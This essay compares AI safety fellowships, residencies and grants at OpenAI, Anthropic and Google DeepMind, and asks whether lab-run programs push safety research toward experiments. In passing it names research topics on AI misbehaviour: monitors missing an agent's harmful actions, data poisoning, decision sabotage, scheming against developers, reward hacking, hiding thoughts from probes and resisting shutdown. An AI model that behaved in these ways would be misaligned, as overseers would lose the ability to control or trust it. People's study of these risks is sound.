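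### The Superalignment grants

OpenAI has also funded safety research by outsiders without bringing them into the company. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Aschenbrenner (2023) announced one such program on December 14, 2023, with applications due by February 18. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funded it with $10 million. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could get grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research.

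OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced funding for research on AI systems more capable than people. It argued that such systems might arrive within ten years, and that training methods that depend on human judgment might then fail. For example, people couldn't reliably tell whether a million lines of complicated code were safe to run. The research directions included interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a strong model behaves after learning from a weaker supervisor.

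Researchers can study weak-to-strong generalization today by letting a small model stand in for the human. The small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a large model trains on those labels. If W is the small model's accuracy, S the accuracy of the large model trained on these labels, and C its accuracy when trained on correct ones, then the fraction

(S − W) / (C − W)

measures how much of its ability the large model shows despite its poor teacher. If W is 60%, C is 90% and S is 75%, the fraction is one half. A value near 1 would be encouraging, because it would mean that the strong model had worked out what its supervisor intended and hadn't copied the mistakes. But a small model's mistakes may be quite unlike a person's.

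Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline. OpenAI told applicants that it generally hoped to pay the compute money directly to graduate students, so that they and not their universities would decide how to use it. OpenAI did not mention mentors from its staff in the announcement. Students therefore had more independence than residents or Anthropic's fellows, though perhaps less help.

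OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship after its first year. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after applications closed. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both helped write the grants announcement, left OpenAI. Leike moved to Anthropic, which now quotes him on its fellowship page recommending the program to applicants.

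### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI took applications for its pilot safety fellowship until May 3, 2026, and promised decisions by July 25. The fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027.

OpenAI's priority areas are safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations (safeguards that still work as models and their use grow), privacy-preserving safety methods, agentic oversight (supervising AI systems that act on a user's behalf), and misuse that could cause severe harm, though other topics are possible. The list is broader than that of the Superalignment grants and closer to the problems of products already on the market. It doesn't include interpretability or systems that surpass people, although OpenAI wants work on questions that matter for "existing and future systems".

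OpenAI is "especially interested" in work that is empirically grounded, technically strong and relevant to other researchers. This is a preference, whereas Anthropic requires its safety fellows to work on an empirical question. A philosopher could in principle propose a paper to OpenAI on the ethics of letting AI agents make purchases for people, which would fit a priority area and count as an output. But among applicants of similar ability, a selector who followed the announcement would probably choose the person with an experiment. The other outputs OpenAI suggests, benchmarks and datasets, also suit experimenters best.

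OpenAI's fellowship is open to people from social science, privacy and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) as well as computer science and cybersecurity. A social scientist, for example, could study whether users notice when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, which would require volunteers and a simulated task but no knowledge of a model's internal workings. OpenAI says it values research ability, technical judgment and execution more than specific credentials, a position close to Anthropic's. It asks for references, but its announcement doesn't describe any tests.

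A fellow studying agentic oversight could use the API credits OpenAI provides to have one OpenAI model carry out tasks in a simulated company while another monitors it, and measure how often the monitor misses a harmful action. Fellows don't have access to internal systems, so staff there would have to repeat the study internally to learn whether OpenAI's own monitoring of its agents has the same weakness.

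Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how the fellows' findings would inform its product decisions, and that participants in such programs usually have no authority over releases. Published papers can still put outside pressure on a company. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any right to review or delay papers, or who owns the results.

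OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the names of the first fellows or their projects, although the program passed its halfway point in late November 2026. The announcement also doesn't give the number of places or the mentors' names. Until papers come out, the program's terms are the main evidence about the kind of research it selects.

### The timing of the announcement

OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media on April 6, 2026, a few hours after The New Yorker published a long investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The Next Web and Farrow himself both pointed out the timing. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team and its AGI Readiness team, which had considered how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. They also reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities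 in its US tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing".

According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not publicly responded to the article's specific claims. The outlet's longer list of closures includes the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

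OpenAI can't have put the fellowship together in a few hours, since it already had dates, an application form and an arrangement with Constellation. But it could have chosen the day of the announcement. Magazines normally ask a company for comment before they publish an investigation, so OpenAI probably knew the article was coming. The Next Web presents no direct evidence that the article prompted the announcement.

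It matters more whether outside fellows can do the work of the teams that OpenAI closed. The Next Web criticized the fellowship for sending outsiders to study safety from a distance without rebuilding what the company had inside. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. A few fellows with credits for public models can't run experiments on that scale or examine a model before its release, but they can publish conclusions that an employee might hesitate to put in writing. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its research, because some members may continue it on other teams. However, The Next Web found that the people most closely associated with safety oversight had largely left or moved to roles with undefined responsibilities.

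### Google DeepMind's student researchers

As far as its public pages show, Google DeepMind runs no comparable safety fellowship of its own. Its main program for outsiders is for student researchers, with openings sorted by degree level and location.

Applicants send a résumé and a transcript. In the listing for Europe, the Middle East and Africa that Opportunity Desk reprinted, Google prefers students who have research experience, have published papers or otherwise contributed to the research community, and can program in a general-purpose language. Students there must also return to their degree afterwards. Google counts publications as an advantage even for a placement that may last only 12 weeks, whereas Anthropic tells applicants that they need none.

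Google doesn't explain how a host team picks a student, but its US postings suggest that teams define their projects first and then look for suitable applicants. In *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026*, Google says that applications may close early if all projects are full, and that the hours, length and location depend on the project and the host's needs. The US terms are looser than those on Google DeepMind's own page, which requires at least four days a week in an office.

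Google accepts a student only if a team with an unfilled project wants that particular student, whereas Anthropic first chooses fellows for their general ability and then lets them choose among the projects that mentors pitch. At Google, a less impressive applicant who knows exactly the right technique can therefore get in ahead of a brilliant one whose interests no host shares. The system probably also favors students who have already met a potential host at a conference or through a supervisor.

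Google reviews applications as they arrive, so timing also matters. Google said applications for the autumn 2026 placements would stay open until November 27, although most of the placements started between August and December. Someone who applied in the last week would have competed for the remaining projects.

A student who wants to work on safety depends on a safety team having a project that season. Google DeepMind's undated *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* took a more direct approach. It asked students interested in safety, security and privacy research in London to describe their most exciting recent project and explain why they had enjoyed reading about someone else's project. Such a form lets a team look for students with the right interests before it offers any places.

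Google doesn't publish how many student researchers it has or how many of them work on safety, and its program page doesn't list their papers. A paper's author list may not identify them either, since a student can be listed under a university or simply as part of Google DeepMind.

Google calls the US program "non-conversion eligible", meaning a host can't directly turn a successful student into an employee, and says it is for students who won't be looking for full-time work after the placement. Students could presumably apply for an ordinary job later, but Google doesn't report how many do. It advertises research internships separately, and Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026) offers $118,000 to $157,000 a year, the same range as for doctoral student researchers.

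Google once had a program much more like OpenAI's. The year-long Google Brain Residency took its first class in 2016 and later became the Google AI Residency. It trained people from other fields in machine learning research and was open to people who weren't students. When OpenAI launched its Scholars program in 2018, it recommended such residencies as a next step for people who had decided to join the field.

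### Other ways into Google DeepMind's safety research

The nearest equivalent to Anthropic's fellowship is a group of Google DeepMind researchers who mentor participants at MATS in London. MATS lists possible projects in advance and tells applicants they don't have to be excited about all of them. One project is to build an environment or dataset for studying defenses against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Another is to build one for decision sabotage, in which a model deliberately steers people toward bad decisions. The mentors include Victoria Krakovna, who studies whether models scheme against their developers and how to control them if they do.

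Google DeepMind staff propose these projects much as Anthropic staff do, but MATS runs the program and pays the participants. Google DeepMind gets help with its safety research without managing a fellowship, but it has less control over who gets in and how the program develops.

Google DeepMind recruits permanent safety staff through open job advertisements. In 2026, *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind* advertised several roles in San Francisco and London on the team that Rohin Shah leads, which aims to reduce existential risks from AI. The notice emphasized that the team wasn't looking for any one type of person. According to the previous year's notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind is hiring*, the first hires would mostly be engineers and later ones would be split more evenly between engineers and scientists. MATS participants and former student researchers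 may well have an advantage, but Google DeepMind doesn't publish how many of its hires come from either group.

Google DeepMind also funds research done elsewhere. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm, invited researchers anywhere in the world to apply for a share of up to $10 million (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The money is for research on what could go wrong when very large numbers of AI agents interact, which tests of a single model may not reveal. These are grants and not placements, so they resemble OpenAI's Superalignment scheme more than a fellowship.

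The company also supports placements for students at an earlier stage, called Google DeepMind Research Ready. The University of Cambridge ran one for eight weeks in July and August 2026 and paid the participants. Each worked on an AI project with a researcher in the university's computer science department, and a doctoral student served as an additional mentor. Because Cambridge researchers supervised the projects, Google DeepMind's priorities probably had little direct influence on the topics.

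### Comparison with Anthropic

| Program | Who picks the project | Access | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Staff pitch ideas, and the fellow chooses one | Mostly public models | Over 35% of past fellows have joined |
| OpenAI Residency | The team assigns it, and the resident helps to define it | Internal systems | Offers to nearly all who perform well; no overall rate |
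| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated; fellows work closely with mentors | Credits for public models | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Google DeepMind student researchers | The host team, apparently before it chooses a student | A host team and, ordinarily, company tools | US placements can't lead directly to a job |

Staff at all three labs strongly influence the research topics, but participants learn their topics at different points. Anthropic's fellows hear project pitches after admission and can turn most of them down. OpenAI's residents know their team before they arrive, though not necessarily much about its work. Google selects each student for a particular project, so the student has little reason to expect a different one.

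Internal access usually comes with employment, probably because a company can hold employees to stricter rules about confidential information. This puts safety fellows at a disadvantage. OpenAI gives its residents, who may work on any part of its research, internal access and a good chance of a job, but it has not promised either to the fellows it pays to study safety.

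## Do the labs also recruit people who do not run experiments?

Anthropic recruits people who do not run experiments, but it mostly wants them to help with experiments or learn to run their own. In 2026 it opened three routes for people other than engineers and early-career researchers. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship takes scholars in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The Anthropic Residency takes senior people from technical fields. The economics and policy workstream of the Fellows Program studies AI's effects on society.

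### What the Conceptual Reasoning fellows will do

The fellowship runs from January 12 to May 8, 2027, mainly in San Francisco. Applicants must have a doctorate, be completing one, or have equivalent research experience. The posting doesn't mention Python or a coding test, but it does require experience using Claude and Claude Code in everyday work. Claude Code lets Claude write and run software, so a fellow who can't program could still build a software test. Later stages typically include a take-home exercise and conversations with possible mentors.

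Anthropic lists four duties for fellows. They should identify open problems in their field and use Claude to make progress on them. They should also identify major societal challenges that call for their field's expertise and assess how well Claude handles them. The other duties are to design evaluations and training environments, and to work with fellows from the same field to build environments around its hardest problems of judgment. Only the first duty would ordinarily lead to research in a fellow's own discipline.

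The five sample projects lean further toward building things for Claude.

| Fellow | Sample project | How Claude's answers would get a score |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | Hard cases that require normative judgment (about what one ought to do or believe) in ethics or formal epistemology | Not stated |
| Cognitive scientist | Tasks in designing experiments and comparing models | Not stated |
| Economist | Problems in modelling, and in working out from data what causes what | Against a known correct answer |
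| Policy scholar | Tasks in regulatory and cost-benefit analysis | Against an expert's scoring guide |
| Legal scholar | Datasets on law relevant to AI policy | Not stated |

A training environment consists of tasks and a way to score a model's attempts at them. During training, the model makes many attempts, and the kinds that score well become more likely. The same tasks can serve as an evaluation, in which Anthropic records the score without changing the model.

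Scoring is the difficult part because, as Anthropic says in introducing the fellowship, many important questions have "no single checkable answer". Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), shows how a philosopher might deal with this. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Others say 1/2, because she already knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing since.

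A test that accepted only 1/3 would train Claude to take a side. The philosopher could instead add a follow-up question about how confident Beauty should be of heads once she learns that it is Monday. Under the usual rule for updating beliefs, someone who started at 1/3 should move to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. Someone who started at 1/2, and split the other half evenly between the two tails wakings, should move to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. A scoring guide could reward either pair and mark down a mixture. But some philosophers reject the usual rule for this case and defend 1/2 both times, so even a test of consistency would favor one side of a philosophical dispute.

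Expert graders would have limits too. If a grader picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, a model that always picks the better one will agree with the grader only 80% of the time. Two such graders would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if their mistakes were independent. From that figure alone, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the graders were unreliable or the two answers were equally good.

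### Is it conceptual research?

Building a good test of this kind takes philosophical skill, and the arguments behind it could make a paper, but the fellow's main product would be a way to measure or train Claude, not a theoretical result. The "conceptual reasoning" in the program's name is mostly something Anthropic wants Claude to do better. Crawford (2026) shared the advertisement on The Faculty Lounge, a blog for law professors, under the headline *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*. Her change from "reasoning" to "research" would lead anyone who read only the headline to expect a different program.

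The 2023 philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) fits the label better. CAIS invited philosophers to clarify the field's conceptual foundations because much of that work had not been done. An Anthropic fellow might do something similar under the first duty, since the company names AI safety among the subjects that need expert judgment. For example, a philosopher could use Claude to study how informing a person differs from manipulating them, though none of the sample projects is like this.

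Anthropic had already tried the same format with scientists. In April 2026, it advertised for STEM Fellows, who had or were completing doctorates in science and engineering, to spend June 15 to September 15 in its San Francisco office (Anthropic, 2026). In both postings, Anthropic asked fellows to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field". The STEM posting was more explicit about the purpose, which was to work toward an "AI scientist". Its fellows would design evaluations that were hard to game, find where models were "confidently wrong", and create data to close gaps in capability.

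The STEM fellows' stipend was about $3,800 a week, while the Conceptual Reasoning fellows will get roughly $6,000 to $10,000. The academic requirement is the same for both, so a doctorate can't explain the difference. Anthropic may need to offer more to attract established lawyers and economists, or it may have raised its rates in the six months between the two postings.

### What the Residency wants from senior people

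The Residency is based on the idea that the ability "to frame a research agenda" becomes more valuable as AI models improve. Anthropic expects senior people from quantitative fields to already have that ability and to mainly lack an understanding of current AI.

Anthropic's hiring gives some support to the first half of this argument. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes a take-home test in which engineers try to speed up a program for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 candidates had taken it since early 2024, and dozens of them now worked at the company. Hume, who leads work on making Anthropic's software run faster, had to redesign the test with his team for each new Claude model. Claude Opus 4 did better than most human applicants under the same time limit.

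Cawley (2026) reported in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* that, by October 2026, at least one Anthropic hiring manager had stopped giving them because Claude was better at them. This is good evidence that quick, correct code has become less scarce, but weaker evidence for the value of senior researchers' judgment, which neither account measures. The same manager told junior engineers that "hunger beats tenure", a different lesson from the one behind the Residency.

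The possible mentors include Ethan Perez and Samuel Marks, who also mentor fellows; Sara Price, who came from data science and leads Anthropic's Alignment Training team; and Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit best known for theoretical work on AI risk, so he might be sympathetic to a resident who prefers theory, but his current team's work is largely experimental.

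Jobmeerkat lists four screening stages for the London version of the role:

1. a recruiter screen
2. a technical assessment
3. a research discussion
4. a reference check

A professor therefore has to pass a technical assessment, as a recent graduate applying for a fellowship does, though the two assessments may be quite different. According to Jobmeerkat's summary, applicants also need to be able to implement ideas quickly, and residents' experiments can cover security and machine learning systems as well as safety. Residents don't need a background in machine learning, and Anthropic gives them time for self-study.

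### Do residents choose their own questions?

Mostly they don't. Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, and the company matches residents to them by interest and background. Residents may be able to influence the match or reshape a problem with their mentor, but the announcement doesn't mention proposing their own.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's reason for recruiting such people. The program's length explains part of the apparent contradiction. A physicist who comes for six weeks, earning the equivalent of about $40,000 to $58,000 for the period, could easily spend half that time learning how language models work. An agenda written in the third week would probably repeat questions that specialists had already settled. Anthropic says the Residency helps people build the understanding they need to apply their skills in a new field, so the company may expect them to set agendas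 only later.

The explanation works less well for a six-month placement. By the fourth month, an experienced scientist should be able to say which of the mentor's questions matter. If Anthropic mainly wants that judgment, it could let residents choose a question in the second half, and the mentor could compare it with the one they were given. The MATS Residency, which lasts at least six months, lets researchers pursue their own agendas from the start.

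Anthropic has advertised a residency before. In the earlier advertisement, *Resident*, it offered placements of 6 to 12 months and asked for Python, linear algebra, calculus and the ability to implement basic deep learning concepts. It described AI research as an empirical science and said it was most excited to hire "researchers from diverse backgrounds who share this perspective". The company has since dropped the requirement for a machine learning background and now seeks more senior people.

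### The economics and policy workstream

Fellows in this workstream study what AI does to society, and some of their questions have little to do with how a model works inside. The project ideas in WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*, a copy of the posting, are:

- measuring AI's economic effects with data from outside the company
- developing new methods for studying labor markets and the future of work
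- analyzing whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, in cybersecurity and biology, as models grow
- measuring how much a custom harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) improves performance
- finding market mechanisms that would make society more resilient to threats from AI
- identifying measurements of AI research that could give early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones

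Most of these need data or experiments. To measure the effect of a harness, for example, a fellow would run the same model on the same tasks with and without it and compare the scores. The question about early warnings also needs conceptual work, because the fellow has to decide what would count as self-improvement before choosing what to measure.

A theorist could probably do most with market mechanisms. For example, a company might buy insurance against a cyberattack that would cost it $50 million. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of the attack from 2% to 1%, a premium equal to the expected loss would fall from $1 million to $500,000. The company would then gain by buying the safeguard if it cost less than $500,000 a year. An economist could extend this on paper to attacks that mainly harm other people, where the company has too little reason to pay for safeguards unless the law makes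 it liable. The economist would need data only to find out whether insurers can estimate the chances of an attack.

The possible mentors are Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory for economics, and Jack Clark, Marina Favaro and Jim Baker for policy, security and society. Anthropic gives two studies of present-day AI as examples of past work: *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues.

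Anthropic has made the criteria friendlier to social scientists. In May 2026, it wanted a strong background in computer science, mathematics or physics, and treated economics or social science as a possible extra. For January 2027, it asks instead for a strong record of empirical research. It still requires fluent Python, so few legal scholars could apply, even though the looser project description would allow a purely legal argument. Anthropic also wants people who can take direction "rather than needing to pursue a predetermined research agenda", which is close to the opposite of what it values in residents.

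### Wider values, or expert help with training?

These programs may show that Anthropic has come to value kinds of thinking that its engineers lack. A philosopher can join without knowing Python and earn more than an Anthropic fellow who runs safety experiments, and the Residency's announcement ranks judgment about what to study above technical skill. But Anthropic has long hired from other fields. According to its *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. Those people moved into AI research, and the company expects its residents to do the same.

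Another interpretation is that Anthropic needs subject expertise to improve its models. As models get better, ordinary graders can no longer tell a good legal analysis from one that only sounds plausible, so the company needs lawyers to write and mark the tests. The Conceptual Reasoning posting's sample projects, its phrase about turning expertise into "working tests", and the wording it shares with the STEM posting all strongly support this interpretation.

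The economics and policy workstream doesn't fit that account, because its fellows primarily use outside infrastructure and aim for a public output. An economist's finding that AI use weakens workers' skills adds to knowledge about society but may not improve Claude. The Residency fits only partly. It uses senior people's expertise in experiments, but it also tries to turn them into AI researchers, which Anthropic wouldn't need to do if it only wanted them to write test questions.

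Anthropic has widened the range of people it recruits much more than the range of methods it wants them to use. The most open part of the three programs is the requirement that Conceptual Reasoning fellows work on problems in their own fields. The time they spend on these problems will depend on the projects Anthropic gives them in January.

Making Claude reason better about ethics or law could also count as safety work. People may rely on models for advice on questions where they can't easily spot a bad argument, and a model that recognizes a hard moral case is less likely to mislead them. But better legal reasoning also makes a model a better product. An outsider could learn more about the program's purpose from whether Anthropic publishes the tests, since other researchers could use them to check any company's model.

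### Reactions from philosophers and legal scholars

Few scholars have commented publicly on the new programs. Crawford called the fellowship a "four-month paid gig" and reprinted the details without giving an opinion, and her post drew no comments. Philosophers have argued much more about whether AI should do philosophy at all, a question that bears on the fellowship's aim of making Claude a partner on questions of judgment.

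*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), an essay on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, bases its case on how people decide what to read. It argues that a journal's name gives readers evidence about evidence, because publication in a leading journal suggests that several demanding experts found a paper's reasoning good. An author's effort gives readers similar evidence. They have more reason to take a respected colleague's words seriously if the colleague chose them than if a model generated them and the colleague merely agreed afterwards.

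This argument would apply even if Claude reasoned very well, because a reader short of time has to judge a paper before working through it. It applies less to a fellow who uses Claude to look for counterexamples and then writes the paper alone. It hardly applies to a fellow who builds tests, since a test has to work regardless of its author's reputation. If Claude's arguments became reliable enough, readers might treat its name as evidence too, as they do a journal's.

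Other philosophers would rather see what AI-assisted work looks like. Weinberg (2026) reported in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the Marc Sanders Foundation would offer a second prize in philosophy of mind, which allows but does not require the use of AI. The prize is a one-time pilot. Authors must remove anything that would reveal their identity, whether a model helped them, or which one. The judges will therefore have to assess each essay on its content, without the evidence about its origins that is important according to the Daily Nous essay.

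Some philosophers already work on Claude directly. In Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude* (2025), Gus Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, pointed out that Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. *How political blinders hinder thought*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises this character training over the fixed rules other companies rely on, and welcomes Anthropic's recognition that an overcautious model has moral downsides. Askell's position shows that a philosopher can have lasting influence at a lab, but her job is permanent, whereas the fellows will have four months.

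The money worries some scholars. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, Cailin O'Connor (2026), a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, asks what the underfunded social sciences will lose by accepting $200 million that Anthropic is offering. She is writing about that offer, not the fellowships, but a similar concern applies to some of the fellows' projects. A policy scholar who writes tasks in cost-benefit analysis for Claude may have to decide how a good answer weighs the costs of regulating AI companies, while one of those companies pays the scholar's salary.

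## Do these programs tilt AI safety toward experiments?

Lab-run programs could push safety research toward experiments even if nobody at a lab considers theory a waste of time. The argument has four steps:

1. Lab staff propose projects that resemble their own research, most of which is experimental.
2. Admission tests favor people suited to those projects.
3. The people admitted publish papers, and the lab hires some of them.
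4. The new employees propose projects for later cohorts.

If all four steps hold, the programs would reinforce the taste of the people who started them.

### From 30% of applicants to 7.5% of hires

In the invented fellowship, theorists made up 300 of the 1,000 applicants but only 6 of the 48 people admitted. Suppose the lab then hires 20% of those theorists and 35% of the other 42 fellows. On average it hires 1.2 theorists and 14.7 others, so theorists go from 30% of applicants to 12.5% of fellows and about 7.5% of new employees.

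It is easier to compare the stages using odds, here the number of theorists for each non-theorist. Each stage multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two groups' success rates:

(300/700) × (2%/6%) × (20%/35%) ≈ 0.082

Odds of 0.082 mean that theorists make up 7.5% of the new employees. Admission matters more than hiring in this example, because theorists would still be only 12.5% of the new employees if the lab hired both groups at 35%.

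Selection at these rates isn't enough to cause a self-reinforcing decline in the share of theorists. Suppose the lab starts with 40 mentors, 8 of them theorists, and everyone it hires becomes a mentor too. The theorists' share of mentors falls from 20% to about 16% after one cohort and 14% after two. It keeps falling toward 7.5% but never goes below that, because theorists make up 7.5% of the hires from every cohort.

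The decline would go further only if the mentors' interests affected who applies or who gets in. If theorists saw few projects that suited them and dropped from 30% to 20% of applicants, their share of new employees would fall to about 4.5%. The claim that the programs reinforce themselves therefore depends on a fifth step, in which the available projects discourage some people from applying.

The example also leaves out the possibility that theorists' interests change. A mathematician who spends four months running experiments may come to prefer them. Changing someone's mind this way is harder to object to than turning them away, but it would leave the field with the same shortage of theory.

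### Which steps have evidence

The best-supported claim is that staff propose projects like their own. Anthropic presents its fellowship as a way to investigate some of the company's "highest priority AI safety research questions", and its mentors pitch the projects. OpenAI researchers also mentor at MATS, where most of their fellows work closely with one or two mentors on something that fits the mentors' ongoing research, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. The group's topics come from the program's "empirical track" and include reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

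There is less evidence that the tests put theorists at a disadvantage. The tests clearly reward programming, but the ratio of 2% to 6% is invented, and nobody has published the pass rates needed to check it.

Many fellows do go on to publish papers and get jobs, but Anthropic doesn't break down its figures for either by type of research. The gap between 20% and 35% is therefore also invented, and a lab might even prefer a theorist who had learned to run experiments.

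Alex Cloud and Nina Panickssery both went from a program to a job at Anthropic and then to mentoring. But fellows can pass on a lab's research interests without being hired. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time remote program in which newcomers work on a mentor's project. For spring 2026, SPAR lists "Anthropic Fellows" as an affiliation for mentors on 6 of its 137 projects. Abhay Sheshadri and Arjun Khandelwal, for example, offered to improve techniques for auditing models or to build new model organisms, both established topics at Anthropic. Uzay Macar proposed tracing a model's behavior to its internal components. Only one of the six, on how AI affects people's search for truth and moral progress, goes well beyond the subjects of Anthropic's safety program.

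Hardly anything is known about whether the choice of projects discourages applicants. One newcomer without technical skills found that most MATS mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses and that it was difficult to find any with room for someone who just wanted to think about intelligence, and was unsure about applying at all. MATS would have to ask people who didn't apply to learn how common this experience is.

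### The mix of projects outside the labs

If labs were the main cause of the tilt, programs run by other organizations should offer noticeably more theory. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for short-term safety research jobs, collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four such programs: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal (a research fellowship in London) and AI Safety Camp (a part-time online program). *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* labels each project and stream with research themes. Garg treats a project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next researchers should learn.

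This approach shows which subjects mentors favor, but not how researchers will study them. SPAR's "Alignment" label, for example, covers both a benchmark that tests whether models let people shut them down and an attempt to define mathematically how "agentic" a reward function (the rule that scores a system's behavior) is. A comparison with the labs requires a count by research method, so the table sorts SPAR's spring 2026 projects that way, based on the mentors' short descriptions.

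| Kind of project | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI models, or tools for them | 70 | Testing how well a model can hide its thoughts from a probe |
| Policy, law, economics and strategy, including biosecurity policy | 46 | Studying whether insurers could cover the risks of frontier AI |
| Definitions, proofs and formal guarantees | 5 | Optimizing a reward function that is known to be partly wrong |
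| Security engineering, biology and mixed projects | 16 | Running a model on a system with no network connection |

The categories are rough. One of the five formal projects also involves building a learning agent, and a few projects in the last row could count as experiments. But theory would be uncommon under any reasonable sorting. SPAR offered 14 projects based on experiments with models for every one based on definitions or proofs. The proportion was similar on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, where 38 of 40 posts involved experiments or tools.

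SPAR differs more from the labs in its range of subjects. A third of its projects were about policy, law or strategy. It labeled eight projects as philosophy of AI and six as AI welfare, which is missing from the fellows' projects that Anthropic advertises. SPAR's range is wider partly because it covers governance and technical research in one program, while Anthropic has a separate workstream for economics and policy.

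MATS also leans toward experiments. In an overview of its winter 2026 streams, MATS used the label "Empirical" nine times and "Theory" twice, alongside labels for policy, biosecurity, security and founding organizations. It still has one or two theory streams, while Anthropic offers its safety fellows none.

Even PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from various sciences into AI safety, counted work on present-day models among its successes. Its third summer program, in 2024, attracted more senior academics than before, and PIBBSS's review of that summer included advances in interpretability among the research highlights. One mentor placed one of the interpretability papers at about the 70th percentile for that subject.

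### How independent are these programs?

The similarity would be stronger evidence if the outside programs had no connection with the labs, but few SPAR mentors work at a lab. Two of the 137 projects had a mentor from Google DeepMind, and none had a mentor who listed a job at Anthropic or OpenAI. Including the six projects with Anthropic fellows brings the total to eight, or about 6%. Most of the other projects came from universities, nonprofits and independent researchers.

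MATS is much closer to the labs, since researchers from all three mentor there, including eleven in Anthropic's group. MATS, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp do not appear to have published what share of their mentors work at labs, so SPAR is the best test of what mentors offer when labs have little direct influence.

Labs can also influence mentors who have never worked for one. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a SPAR project to detect the harmful behaviors described in the Anthropic fellows' study of agentic misalignment. Several mentors at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, offered projects on inoculation prompting, a training method that Anthropic uses in its products to limit the side effects of reward hacking. Another mentor suggested building agents to read attribution graphs, diagrams that Anthropic's fellows made easier to produce. A useful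 tool or a striking result attracts researchers wherever they work. This is ordinary scientific influence, and theorists can have it too, but labs have more money and computing power to produce such results.

The programs also share participants. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of 647 people who had done at least one of nine fellowships, found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done more than one. Among the technical programs, 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches engineering skills for safety research. The analysis doesn't show which fellowships supply which labs.

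Applicants have a reason to suit several programs at once. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, including 13 on questions from specific mentor groups, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The applicant recommends polishing the general MATS answers because most other fellowships ask similar questions. Applicants who do this will probably look much the same to every program.

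### Have experiments simply become the better research?

Another explanation is that researchers turned to experiments because the ones they wanted to run had become possible. When Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues published the off-switch game in 2016, no machine understood language well enough to be asked why it resisted being turned off. Argument and proof were among the few ways to study the problem. In spring 2026, Christos Ziakas of Imperial College London and Elliott Thornley of MIT offered a SPAR project called Shutdown-Bench, which would test whether language models remain willing to be shut down across many situations.

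Hadfield-Menell himself, now at MIT, proposed two SPAR projects that spring. One was a benchmark of how well models infer from a conversation what a user wants, and the other was a new kind of coding agent. This doesn't show that he has given up theory, since he may offer beginners experiments while doing theory himself. But he works at a university, so no lab's admission test or hiring decision explains his choice of experimental projects.

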